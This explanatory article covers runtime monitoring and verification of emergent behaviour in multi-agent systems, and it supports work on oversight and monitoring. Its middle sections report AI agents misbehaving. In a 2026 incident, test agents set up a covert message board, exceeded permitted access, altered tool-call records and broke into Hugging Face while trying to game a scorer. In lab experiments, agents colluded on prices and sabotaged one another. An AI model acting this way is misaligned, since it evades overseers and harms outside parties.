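# Runtime monitoring and control of emergent behaviour in multi-agent systems

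## What emergent behaviour and runtime monitoring are

A multi-agent system is a group of agents that affect one another through messages, shared resources or a shared environment. Examples include robots that share warehouse aisles and AI models that split a programming job. Such a group can show emergent behaviour, which is behaviour that nobody designed into any of its members. Runtime monitoring means watching the group while it works so that its operators can notice this behaviour early and stop or correct it if they can.

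An agent is a program, robot or AI model that observes its surroundings and chooses actions towards a goal. Many current agents are built on large language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes these agents as a model plus a "harness". The harness is ordinary code that calls the model in a loop, runs the tools the model requests, such as a web search or a program, and returns the results. Tool calls pass through this code, so it is a convenient place to attach a monitor.

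### Events, traces, properties and monitors

The basic vocabulary comes from runtime verification, the branch of computer science that checks running systems against precise statements. *Introduction to Runtime Verification* (Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, 2018) explains it with a traffic light. An event is one recorded step, such as the light turning green. A trace is the sequence of events from one run, such as green, yellow, red, green. In a multi-agent system, an event might be a message, a tool call or a change to a shared file.

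A property is a statement that is true or false of any trace. Mathematically, it is the set of traces that satisfy the statement. For example, "Yellow never comes directly after red" allows the trace green, yellow, red but rules out green, red, yellow. Engineers can write the same property as an English sentence, a state diagram or a formula in temporal logic, which is a notation for the order of events. They can check only properties that depend on what they chose to record. If a trace contains only the order of the colours, they cannot use it to check whether green lasted 30 seconds.

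A monitor is a program that reads events as they occur and reports whether a property holds or behaviour looks abnormal. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) gives a formal definition: a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict. It argues for at least three verdicts, which are true, false and inconclusive. The verdict on a rule that something must never happen is usually inconclusive, because the next event could still break the rule. Other monitors need no written rule and instead report departures from a baseline, the record of normal behaviour.

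### What makes a behaviour emergent

The most useful exact definition comes from the philosopher Mark Bedau's *Weak Emergence* (1997). It starts from a system of parts, a rule for how each part's state changes, and the external conditions, meaning the starting state plus any later inputs and accidents. A global pattern is weakly emergent if someone with all this information can derive it, but only by simulating the interactions step by step.

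Bedau's illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Some starting patterns are easy to forecast, such as a two-by-two block, which never changes. But the R pentomino, a pattern of five cells, grows and throws off debris unpredictably, and could in principle grow forever. Bedau reports in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* that it settles down after 1,103 steps, and that the only way to find this out is to let the game run. Under a different rule that makes every cell alive at the next step, it is trivial to work out whether the pattern grows forever.

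The definition concerns which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has found them. A faster computer makes no difference because it would still have to go through the steps. Some philosophers object that a notion based on what people can derive describes the limits of knowledge rather than a feature of the world. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* sets out to answer this objection. The dispute changes little for an operator, since either way someone has to run the system, or a simulation of it, to find out what it does.

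Bedau's observation about two variants of the Game of Life matters more for monitoring. Their exact outcomes can only be found by simulation, but their general tendencies are very regular. Under one rule, every starting pattern quickly collapses into a few small, stable shapes, while under the other, chaos spreads from nearly every starting pattern. People learned these regularities by watching many runs, not by deriving them from the rules. A monitor with a baseline likewise depends on being able to learn what is normal from past runs, even where theory cannot predict it.

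Engineers use the word more loosely. Mogul, in *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, applies it to complex systems whose unexpected behaviour is hard to predict from their components. In *Emergent Misbehavior*, the computer scientist John Rushby considers whether such failures are emergent or just unexpected and answers "probably the latter", though he thinks it may still help to treat them as a separate kind of failure. Philosophers reserve "strong emergence" for wholes with causal powers that their parts cannot explain, while Adcock, Jackson and colleagues, in the systems-engineering handbook article *Emergence*, use the same phrase for behaviour that nobody expected before a test, a simulation or live operation revealed it. Axelsson (2022), in *What Systems Engineers Should Know About Emergence*, proposes replacing the classes with a continuum, arguing that an engineer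 mainly needs to know how difficult a behaviour will be to deal with.

*Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025), a text for security engineers, defines emergent behaviour in groups of AI agents as dynamics or capabilities that arise from interaction and that nobody programmed into any single agent. This sense suits monitoring, so emergent behaviour here means a pattern in the whole system that arises from interaction and that no single agent's specification contains. It need not be harmful or surprising.

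### A thousand agents that all keep the rule

Suppose that 1,000 agents look up records in one shared service. Each agent keeps to a limit of 5 requests a second, and the service can handle 2,000 requests a second. If all the agents are busy at once, they send 1,000 × 5 = 5,000 requests a second, and the service fails. It is overloaded whenever more than 400 agents work at full speed. Every agent's trace satisfies the property "at most 5 requests a second", so an engineer who checks the logs one agent at a time finds no violation. The overload appears only in the combined trace, which violates the property "at most 2,000 requests a second".

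Bedau would call this overload "resultant" rather than emergent, because a single multiplication predicts it. It is emergent only in the engineers' sense. It would come much closer to Bedau's stricter sense if each agent held back when the service reported a heavy load and returned when it reported spare capacity, with the reports arriving a few seconds late. Many agents would then leave together, read that the service was free, and come back together. In *Handling emergent resource use oscillations*, Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam (2005) studied swings of this kind, caused by delayed status information, and described such dysfunctions as the collective effect of locally reasonable decisions.

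The difference is feedback, which *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) uses to classify emergence. In the plain overload, influence runs only from the agents to the service. Once the state of the service changes what the agents do next, the size and timing of the swings depend on delays, chance and the details of each agent's rule. For all but the simplest rules, an engineer will probably have to simulate the group or watch it.

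### Why the whole is hard to predict

The number of possible joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents. If 10 agents each have 20 local states, such as "waiting for a reply" or "writing to the shared file", the group has 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³, joint states, each a combination of all ten agents' local states. A program that examined a million of them every second would need about four months. With an eleventh agent, it would need six and a half years. Real systems never reach many of these combinations, and good algorithms avoid listing them one by one, but the growth is still severe and is known as the state explosion problem. A language-model agent has far more than 20 local states, because its state includes all the text it is currently working from.

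The number of possible interactions grows too. A group of *n* agents contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,200 agents form 719,400 pairs and about 287 million groups of three. Most pairs may never exchange a message, but a shared file or service can connect any of them. Leucker and Schallhart judged in 2008 that analysis before execution was "next to impossible" for software made of autonomous agents, because the overall behaviour depends so heavily on the agents involved.

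### Four ways of checking

Engineers can check a system against a property using testing, verification before deployment, runtime verification and runtime enforcement. The example of the overloaded service shows how much engineers can establish with each method.

Testers run the system on chosen inputs and compare the results with what they expected. A failed test proves there is a fault, but a passed test covers only the runs they tried. A tester who runs one agent finds it within its limit, and a tester who runs 300 at full speed measures 1,500 requests a second and also finds nothing wrong.

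Verification before deployment works on a mathematical model of the system. In model checking, for example, a computer explores all the states of the model and either proves the property or returns a counterexample. The result covers every run of the model, including those nobody would think to test, but it applies to the real system only as far as the model is accurate. The checker finds the overload if the engineers include the service's capacity in the model, but if they model only the agents, it proves that each one keeps to 5 requests a second and misses the overload.

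Runtime verification checks the trace of the real system. Leucker and Schallhart contrast it with model checking, which has to establish that all the traces a system can produce belong to the set the property allows. Runtime verification has to establish this only for the trace at hand, which is often a much easier computation. It also needs no model, so it works on components whose insides nobody can inspect. However, it covers only the behaviour that actually occurs. A monitor that counts arrivals at the service can report a violation in the first second that the count passes 2,000, and the verdict is correct if the count is. But a month without violations doesn't show that the system can never produce one. Runtime verification in the strict sense also only detects violations, so the service may already be down when the monitor reports one.

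Runtime enforcement blocks, delays or changes actions so that the violation does not happen. A gateway in front of the service could release 2,000 requests each second and hold the rest. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, a design for monitoring language-model agents, proves that a gate of this kind prevents violations under four conditions:

- Every action that matters passes through the gate.
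- The gate decides on one action at a time, from an accurate record of what has already taken effect.
- It rejects every action that would break the property.
- A rejection, or a failure of the monitor itself, really does stop the action.

The proof is a short induction. The system starts with an empty history, which is safe. Blocking an action leaves the history unchanged, and the gateway releases an action only if the history stays safe. The conditions are hard to meet in practice. If two copies of the gateway both read a count of 1,999 and both release a request, the service receives 2,001. Enforcement also delays the agents' work, because the gateway holds back 3,000 requests each second when every agent runs at full speed.

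### Observe, interpret, influence

A monitoring framework has three tasks. It observes the system, interprets the observations and influences what happens next. For the shared service, a minimal loop that repeats every second could look like this:

1. Count the requests that reached the service in the last second, from all agents together.
2. Compare the count with a warning level of, say, 1,800. If it is higher, work out which agents are sending the requests and why.
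3. If the load is a danger to the service, lower each agent's limit from 5 requests a second to 1. Then return to step 1 and check whether the load has fallen.

The place where requests are counted is crucial because it limits what a monitor can judge. Ferrando shows that if two histories require different verdicts but produce the same observations, no monitor limited to those observations can be right about both. A monitor on a single agent records 5 requests a second whether the other 999 agents are idle or busy, so no analysis of that data can determine the load on the service. Control also requires more than observation, because a component that only listens can report an action but cannot block it.

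Interpretation is the least mechanical step. A count of 5,000 might come from a busy morning, from a bug that makes agents repeat their requests, or from agents that coordinate in a way their operator never intended, and the remedies differ. *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (2026), a research agenda for software services that agents use and provide, calls for frameworks to detect unintended coalitions, monopolised resources and coordinated misinformation, most of which a request counter would miss.

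An intervention also changes the monitored system. If the counts arrive late, step 3 could cause the swings that Klein and colleagues described. Ferrando's design therefore records each intervention and its outcome as another event, so the next round of checks can take them into account.

### From 2001 to groups of language models

Research on agents and on runtime verification took shape at about the same time. Around 2000, some software engineers proposed building complex programs out of autonomous agents that decide on their interactions at runtime, since designers could not foresee every interaction. According to Bartocci and colleagues, the first workshop on runtime verification was held in 2001 and became a yearly conference in 2010. Doubts about assurance came early. *Challenges and Directions for Engineering Multi-agent Systems* (2012) repeats Lou Mazzucchelli's remark that a system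 with emergent behaviour is equivalent to a specification that reads "surprise me". Much of the early work on assurance relied on model checking, with tools such as MCMAS, and *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) traces two current verification methods for language-model agents to that tradition. From 2023, frameworks such as AutoGen and CAMEL gave language models roles such as planner, critic and executor. Each model's output reshapes the context in which the next one works, as *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) points out. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, considers it impractical for now to verify a whole pipeline that contains a large language model before it runs, and turns to runtime verification for complementary assurance. In *Agentic AI needs a science of interaction*, De Domenico (2026) expects that understanding how agents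 interact will matter as much as improving what each can do alone.

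## Why checking each agent separately misses group failures

A thousand agents can overload a service even when each keeps to its own limit. The evidence on whether real groups of AI agents fail in ways that checks on single agents would miss consists of one serious incident and several sets of laboratory experiments. Most of it dates from 2026.

### Three types of failure

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide group failures into three types:

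- Miscoordination, when agents with compatible goals get in each other's way. For example, two delivery robots meet in a narrow aisle and each waits for the other to reverse.
- Conflict, when agents with incompatible goals work against each other. For example, two assistants keep cancelling each other's bookings of the same meeting room.
- Collusion, when agents cooperate although other people need them to act independently. For example, the pricing agents of competing shops all keep their prices high.

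Miscoordination, conflict and collusion all take at least two agents, so a tester who runs one agent at a time can't observe them. People tend to notice miscoordination and conflict sooner than collusion, because these usually spoil somebody's work and that person complains. Collusion may harm only outsiders, and colluding agents can score very well on whatever their operators measure.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

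In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The incident was closest to collusion, because OpenAI meant the agents to work alone but they found each other and cooperated. OpenAI's technical report covers events from April to July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) mainly covers 7 to 13 July. METR evaluates AI models independently of their developers. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI for this investigation, but they did not check OpenAI's account of the earlier months.

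The agents that broke in were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given software flaw. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. But the sandboxes all fetched software from one internal package service, and the agents came into contact through it.

The contact began in training. On 12 May, an agent could not reach a file its task depended on, so it left a note in the package service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own, and the collection grew into a message board. The agents did not need to hack the service, because OpenAI had given them a shared login. By 26 May, agents had used information from the board to get onto the internet, which was off limits. Around that date, a team inside OpenAI noticed both an agent using the board and the forbidden internet access, but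 the board stayed in use.

On 27 June, a security tool flagged a port sweep, a scan that looks for open services on a network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and recognised that the agents were using the package service as a message board and a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. By then, agents had held administrator access to the service for a day.

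The agents' traffic grew until the package service failed late on 4 July. A monitoring alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders found signs of an administrator-level compromise. They took the service offline, withdrew the shared login from new jobs, blocked the vulnerable routes and, on 6 July, started a fresh copy without the old messages. But the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents still did not know about the board or see why communication between agents mattered. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

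A new board was up by 8 July, and the agents now wrote their messages in folder names. According to OpenAI, these agents ran on a model it had trained while the first board existed, so the habit of posting messages had apparently persisted after the earlier messages were erased. METR counted 1,188 messages from 53 agents in the first three hours of what became the main board.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face using credentials and discoveries they shared on the board. They ran commands on 41 production workers, which process datasets for the site, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI did not notice. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attackers had reached OpenAI's data.

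On 19 July, when agents were already attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, a security tool detected unusual requests from accounts linked to the package service. That alert led responders on 20 July to Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials and that OpenAI's package service had appeared in its own investigation. The same day, OpenAI disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that they had created.

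OpenAI's staff saw the board around 26 May and again on 27 June, and its tools raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. The alerts reported a network scan, a failed service and odd account activity, but none reported the plainest sign of trouble, which was that agents were communicating without permission. A rule that no agent may read what another agent wrote would have been easy to state, and the agents would have broken it on 13 May, more than eight weeks before the intrusion. The repair in early July had a similar gap, since it closed particular routes through the package service but left the agents free to look for others.

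### How large the group was and what drew agents to it

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents, starting on 7 July. METR found that about 1,200 of them took part in the main board and posted over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. METR also found that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Once the attack was under way, over 90% of the agents already established on the board joined it.

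The agents organised themselves in ways that nobody at OpenAI had specified. One agent acted as coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to it. Agents also settled on conventions for claiming a job or calling a halt. Their main project was based on a shared mistake. They expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer they had reached in an unintended way, although OpenAI ran no such check, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how this scorer worked.

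METR concluded that the group reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own task, because the results would help the others. An agent on its own has no reason to do that, so no test of single agents would reveal the tendency. METR could not tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them, and the agents never found the general method of cheating they were looking for during the period it studied. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, there is no evidence so far that any agent tried to report the group or stop it.

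Unsolved tasks seem to have driven agents to the board. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, yet these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a task that some model had solved ((93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47). OpenAI also found that agents could become more likely to use the board the longer they worked. Both findings come from OpenAI's investigation after the incident, but they suggest that operators of future tests should most closely watch agents that are working on unsolved tasks or have been working for a long time.

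### Collusion, overload and conflict in the laboratory

Nobody can rerun an incident with the agents kept apart, but experiments allow more control. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a series of experiments, all with groups of the company's Claude models.

In the pricing experiment, three to eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. Economists call this a Bertrand game. Buyers go to the cheapest seller, so each seller gains by undercutting the rest, and in the simplest version competition pushes the price down to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. After Anthropic removed every direct means of communication, the agents still used the public list of offers to match one another's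 prices to the penny.

The version without messages is harder to monitor. A monitor that reads the agents' conversations would find an agreement in the first version but nothing in the second, and it is ordinary for a shop to match a rival's price. An investigator would have to compare all the sellers' prices with those that competition should produce. Outside Anthropic's set-up, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) also found, in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, that pricing agents quickly reach prices and profits above the competitive level, partly because they avoid starting price wars. Small, innocent-looking changes to the wording of the instructions greatly affected how high the prices went. An agent that behaved well in one test may therefore behave differently after a routine edit to its prompt.

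Other failures came from agents behaving alike. In one run, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their copy of a shared project the same name. In another experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and had 117 jobs accepted, or about one for every 20,000 requests.

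Testing a single agent reveals little about how often many agents will fail together. Suppose each of 100 agents makes a harmful choice in 1% of situations, and all of them face the same situation. If they choose independently, the chance that ten or more make the harmful choice is less than one in ten million. If they are identical copies that always choose alike, there is a 1% chance that all 100 make it. A tester who measures one agent gets 1% in both cases. Real groups fall somewhere in between, and finding out where requires observing several agents at once.

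Anthropic's experiment on conflict was based on a problem it had seen in real use. Three copies of the same model, each on its own machine, had to rewrite a shared program on a fourth machine in a new programming language. Anthropic assigned each copy a different language and did not tell it about the others. It ran this test 120 times with each model, for four hours each time. With every model, agents soon treated the others' changes as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage one another. They disabled one another's accounts, automatically shut down one another's programs and disguised harmful code as another agent's work.

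With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, often with apologies and a request for a human to step in. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most fights either ended with one agent locking the others out or did not end at all. Some of the strongest models first shut out their rivals and only later reversed it, so greater ability did not simply make agents more peaceful. Someone who looked only at the final state of those runs would have recorded an amicable settlement. The cause does not appear in any one agent's instructions, because a request to rewrite a program in Rust is harmless until another agent has orders to rewrite it in Go.

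Groups also failed to pool what they knew. Anthropic divided the facts about a decision, such as whom to hire, among four agents. The facts they had in common favoured the wrong option, while individual agents held the decisive evidence for the right one. Over 400 runs per model, groups built on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups built on the other models between 17% and 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, which shows that the models could do the reasoning and that the groups' errors came from the discussion.

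Sometimes the usual measures even improve as cooperation disappears. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a computer game. Agents on the older models proposed hundreds of conflicting changes and abandoned most of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each agent stayed within its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high acceptance rate with real work on shared files, a difference that tracking accepted changes alone would have missed.

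### One agent for each user, or one for everybody

The goals in Anthropic's conflict experiment were incompatible, but everyday requests usually leave room for compromise. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested this milder case in *Worse Together*, using five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in 77 scenarios. In each scenario, several users draw on one limited resource, and either each user has a separate agent or one coordinating agent serves them all. The researchers chose requests that current models can handle individually, so that any difference would come from coordination.

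The table gives the results for two Claude models, Opus 5 and then Sonnet 5. The agents in these teams could message one another.

| What the users share | Measure | One agent per user | One agent for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Value of finished jobs, compared with the best possible | 30% / 12% | 64% / 32% |
| A queue for merging code | Value of merged changes, compared with the best possible | 81% / 78% | 92% / 93% |
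| A clinic's calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% / 65.3% | 84.3% / 74.2% |

In the fourth environment, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip, and one user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinating agent honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

The transcripts suggest different causes in different environments. In the computing budget environment, many agents never did anything. As teams grew from four to sixteen, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10% for Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent that does nothing breaks no rule and raises no error, so a monitor that looks for bad actions would miss it.

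In the group orders, the agent placing the order often had not read the special request by the time it ordered. The request was sent to that agent in 94% to 99% of cases, but it had entered the agent's working text before the order in only 47% to 67%. Orders respected the request 56% to 68% of the time when it had entered the working text, and only 19% to 36% of the time otherwise. Someone checking only the logs of sent messages would conclude that nearly every ordering agent had the information. In the clinic, teams often failed to act on information that an agent did have. When patients' details arrived over several calls, at least one agent held all the relevant facts by the end in 80% of the cases where an Opus 5 team failed to book the patient in time.

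Agents also interfered with one another. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, whereas Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so monitoring only results would tend to miss the problem.

The coordinating agent sees every user's request, so the comparison measures the effect of dividing information and responsibility, rather than the effect of interaction alone. The gap also depends on the setup. In the clinic, teams given better instructions outperformed the coordinator, and Opus 5 teams did better when their agents relied on shared patient notes and could not message each other (81.0% against 69.5%). Claude models judged whether agents had consented to interference, and nobody compared these judgements with human ones. Few groups will be able to repeat the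 work soon, because one pass through 74 of the scenarios with an Opus 5 team uses about 3.4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

### Gains from cooperation

Agents can also do better in a group than alone. Anthropic also had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own machine and the same instructions. The agents shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were new and real. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 9.9 flaws per million tokens. Agents that worked independently found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 3.2 per million.

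The comparison overstates the group's advantage, because the independent agents were told to search only the core of each project, and about half of the group's finds were elsewhere. Within the core code, Anthropic judged the two methods about equally efficient. But only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so an operator who banned cooperation would have missed most of the 266. The agents in the group had also built themselves tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw without being told to, which is emergent behaviour an operator would want to keep.

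Teams of agents can also be more effective than single agents while behaving worse. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 tasks to a simulated consultancy and a simulated software team. Although developers train each model to behave ethically, the teams behaved less ethically than single agents. Anthropic sums up the teams' solutions as "less ethical yet more effective". This is an uncomfortable result for operators, because the effectiveness that justifies using a team improves as its conduct gets worse.

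It is unclear how often teams of agents are worth their cost. *Do More Agents Help?* (Lin, 2026) compared six multi-agent systems with a single agent that had the same tools, using the older model GPT-4.1. At most one of the six did better, and the other five trailed by 2.6 to 11.3 percentage points and cost more. In a separate test, however, a workflow that formed while the system ran beat the best fixed team by more than 20 points. CooperBench tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 652 programming tasks. Pairs of agents succeeded 25% of the time, roughly 50% less often than one agent that did both halves of the work. These models are about a year old, and Anthropic's game experiment suggests that newer ones collide less, so the figures are probably out of date.

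### What simpler checks would have caught

Some of these failures arguably only look like group failures. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) sorts the breakdowns of seven agent frameworks into 14 kinds and three families: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of the finished work. Only the misalignment family is about interaction. A clearer specification or a stricter final test might prevent many of the other failures without anyone monitoring the agents' messages. A limit on how often each agent could ask for a slot would also have stopped the flood of requests in Anthropic's job queue.

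The same objection applies to the Hugging Face incident. Agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and then joined it. Someone who read a single transcript at the right moment would have known that something was badly wrong, even though some agents had altered the records of their tool calls. OpenAI's later tests also suggest that its usual safeguards, which it had switched off for the evaluation, would have flagged much of the activity. OpenAI also reviewed one training run behind the main model and found that the model had increasingly probed systems outside its tasks, and that training had sometimes rewarded this. This was a fault in individual agents, so checking them separately could have found it.

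Better isolation might have prevented the incident. Without a shared, writable package service, the agents would have had no board there. But isolation has to cover everything that agents share, and METR found that these agents also exchanged information through other parts of the package service and through outside websites.

The incident is weaker evidence for monitoring interactions than its scale suggests. It shows that a group can do more damage than its members could do alone, but much of the misconduct was visible in individual agents. The price matching and the botched group decisions are better evidence, although they harmed no one. In those experiments, an agent can meet every standard that applies to it alone, and the failure can be seen only by comparing agents.

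The laboratory results are also limited, because the researchers built the situations to produce friction. Paliskara and colleagues describe the problem behaviours as findings from "simulated settings", and AI models helped to write every scenario. Anthropic expects agents in real use to act less alike than its copies did, because they will have different histories and often different makers. Those differences should make synchronised mistakes rarer, though they could make misunderstandings more common. The 98% truce rate and the other percentages are therefore not forecasts for a real office or market. The incident is not a forecast either, because although nobody staged it, it involved an unreleased model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork, on a test full of unsolved tasks.

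## Checking a multi-agent design before it runs

Before deployment, engineers can study a model of the whole group of agents to look for problems that tests of single agents can't reveal, such as price matching or a botched group decision. If the model is small, a computer can check every state the model can reach. For some kinds of group, a proof can cover any number of agents. Otherwise, engineers can simulate the group many times and estimate how often it fails. It is particularly hard to build a realistic model of a group of language-model agents.

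### Model checking with two agents and one file

Suppose that agents A and B edit one shared file, and an engineer wants to prove that they never write to it at the same time. In the first design, an agent looks at whether the other is writing and, if not, goes ahead. Each agent can therefore be idle, ready (it has looked and found the file free) or writing, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 joint states. The agents move one at a time, in any order, under these rules:

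- An idle agent becomes ready if the other agent is not writing.
- A ready agent starts writing.
- A writing agent finishes and becomes idle.

The model checker starts from the state in which both agents are idle. It lists every state that one move can lead to, then every state that a further move can lead to, and so on until it finds nothing new or finds a violation. Here it finds a violation after four moves and returns the path as a counterexample:

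1. A finds the file free and becomes ready.
2. B finds the file free and becomes ready.
3. A starts writing.
4. B starts writing.

A tester could easily miss this, because it happens only if B looks in the short interval between A's look and A's first write.

The engineer repairs the design with a lock. An agent that wants to write now waits first, and a waiting agent takes the lock and starts writing in one indivisible step, provided the other is not writing. The checker finds eight reachable states, and in none of them are both agents writing. This proves that the agents never write at the same time in a run of any length, because even an endless run stays within those eight states.

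The engineer also wants every waiting agent to get its turn eventually. A counterexample would be a run in which an agent waits forever, so the checker looks for a loop. It finds one in which B keeps waiting while A repeatedly starts waiting, takes the lock and finishes. A first-come, first-served queue removes the loop. The model must then record which agent came first when both are waiting, which brings the number of states back to nine. A waiting agent now starts writing after at most four more moves.

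The second proof depends on the easily overlooked assumption that a writing agent always finishes. If the engineer adds a possible crash while an agent holds the lock, the checker finds a run in which the other agent waits forever.

### What a coalition can bring about

With the plain lock and no queue, B writes in some runs but not in others. Ordinary temporal logics can express that something happens in every run or in some run. When agents have different goals, an engineer may instead want to know whether B can guarantee that it writes, whatever A does.

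*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) introduced a logic for reasoning about what a group of agents can achieve. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ is true in a state if the agents in the coalition C have a strategy that makes φ true whatever the other agents do. If C contains all the agents, the formula means that some run from that state satisfies φ, since together they can produce any run. If C is empty, it means that every run from that state satisfies φ.

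The first example is a processor that needs access to a memory cell. Engineers had checked a real design with a formula that was true if all the processors, acting together, could give it access. A design can pass that check even if the other processors can lock one out permanently. The stronger formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩ requires that processor *a* can get access whatever the others do.

Coalition formulas are useful for checking for group failures that single-agent tests miss. An engineer worried about collusion can check whether any two agents have a joint strategy for overspending a shared budget. A designer can also check whether a controller has a strategy for keeping the system in safe states forever, and the same computation can produce that strategy.

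The algorithm works backwards to find out whether a coalition can reach a goal. It starts with the set of states in which the goal is already true, then repeatedly adds every state from which the coalition can force the next state into the set, until the set stops growing. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of transitions in the model, but the state explosion problem remains.

Partial information makes the problem much harder. Suppose an agent faces a safe and does not know the code. For every possible code, some sequence of digits opens the safe, so a careless definition of "strategy" would imply that the agent can open it. A sound definition requires the agent to act the same way in all situations it cannot tell apart. Alur and colleagues showed that the general problem is undecidable with partial information, meaning that no algorithm can answer every case correctly.

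*MCMAS* (Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi, 2015) describes a model checker of the same name that considers only strategies that depend on an agent's current local state, not its whole history. The user specifies each agent's local states, its actions, which actions it may take in each state, and how its state changes in response to all the agents' actions. The environment is modelled as another agent. Properties can refer to time, coalitions and knowledge. An agent "knows" a fact if the fact is true in every reachable state that looks the same to that agent as the current one, so an engineer can check, for example, that no bidder ever learns a rival's price.

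MCMAS stores sets of states as compact diagrams instead of listing them one by one. According to Lomuscio and colleagues, such techniques have made it possible to check systems with 10²⁵ or more states. A system of 19 agents with 20 local states each would have about 10²⁵ states if every combination were reachable.

### A swarm that loses one of its robots

*Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems* (Dixon, Winfield and colleagues, 2012) applies model checking to an algorithm that had already run on real robots. This "alpha algorithm" is meant to keep a swarm together using only short-range radio. Each robot drives forward and counts the robots within range. If the count falls below a threshold, α, the robot turns round, on the assumption that it is leaving the swarm. Once it regains contact, it turns in a random direction to keep the swarm from clumping.

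Real robots move continuously, so the researchers had to simplify by placing them on a square grid whose edges wrap round, with at most one robot per square, four directions of travel and a radio range of one square. They set α to 1, so a robot counted as connected if it could detect at least one other. The property was that every robot is connected infinitely often, meaning that a robot that loses contact always regains it.

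Whether the property held depended on how the model handled timing. The researchers first let the robots move at different speeds, because real robots have no common clock. The property failed in every case they tried, but in the failing runs one robot could take many steps before another reacted. It also failed when the robots took turns. It held only when all the robots moved at once, in which case two robots always found each other again on grids from 5 × 5 to 8 × 8. The researchers concluded that simultaneous movement was the best model, because the real robots travel at nearly the same speed and check their connections several times per step. This argument is plausible, but they made it after seeing the results, and the checker could not test it.

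With three robots, the property failed even when they all moved at once. In one counterexample, every robot follows the algorithm correctly. Two travel north together while the third heads south. After one step the third is out of range, so it turns round and follows. The other two still detect each other, so their rule doesn't make them turn back. All three move at the same speed, so the third never catches up.

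The failure persisted when the researchers doubled the radio range and when they raised α to 2. They then saw failures of the same form in a separate simulation. Julien Nembrini, whose thesis introduced the algorithm, had already described the weakness, which appears when only one link joins part of a swarm to the rest. Model checking confirmed this known flaw with only three robots, and the counterexample shows exactly how it arises.

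The property was also weaker than swarm designers would want. With four or more robots, it could hold even if the swarm had split into two groups, as long as each robot kept a neighbour. Dixon acknowledges in *Verifying Properties of Robot Swarms* (2015) that it "isn't exactly what we need". A model checker cannot detect that the requirement it was given is the wrong one.

The state explosion problem limited checking to small swarms. On an *n* × *n* grid, one robot has *n* × *n* × 4 × 2 states (its position, direction and mode), and *r* robots have that number to the power *r*. On a 5 × 5 grid, this gives 40,000 states for two robots and 8 million for three. Experiments with the alpha algorithm typically used about 40 robots, which would have about 10¹⁰⁸ states on an 8 × 8 grid.

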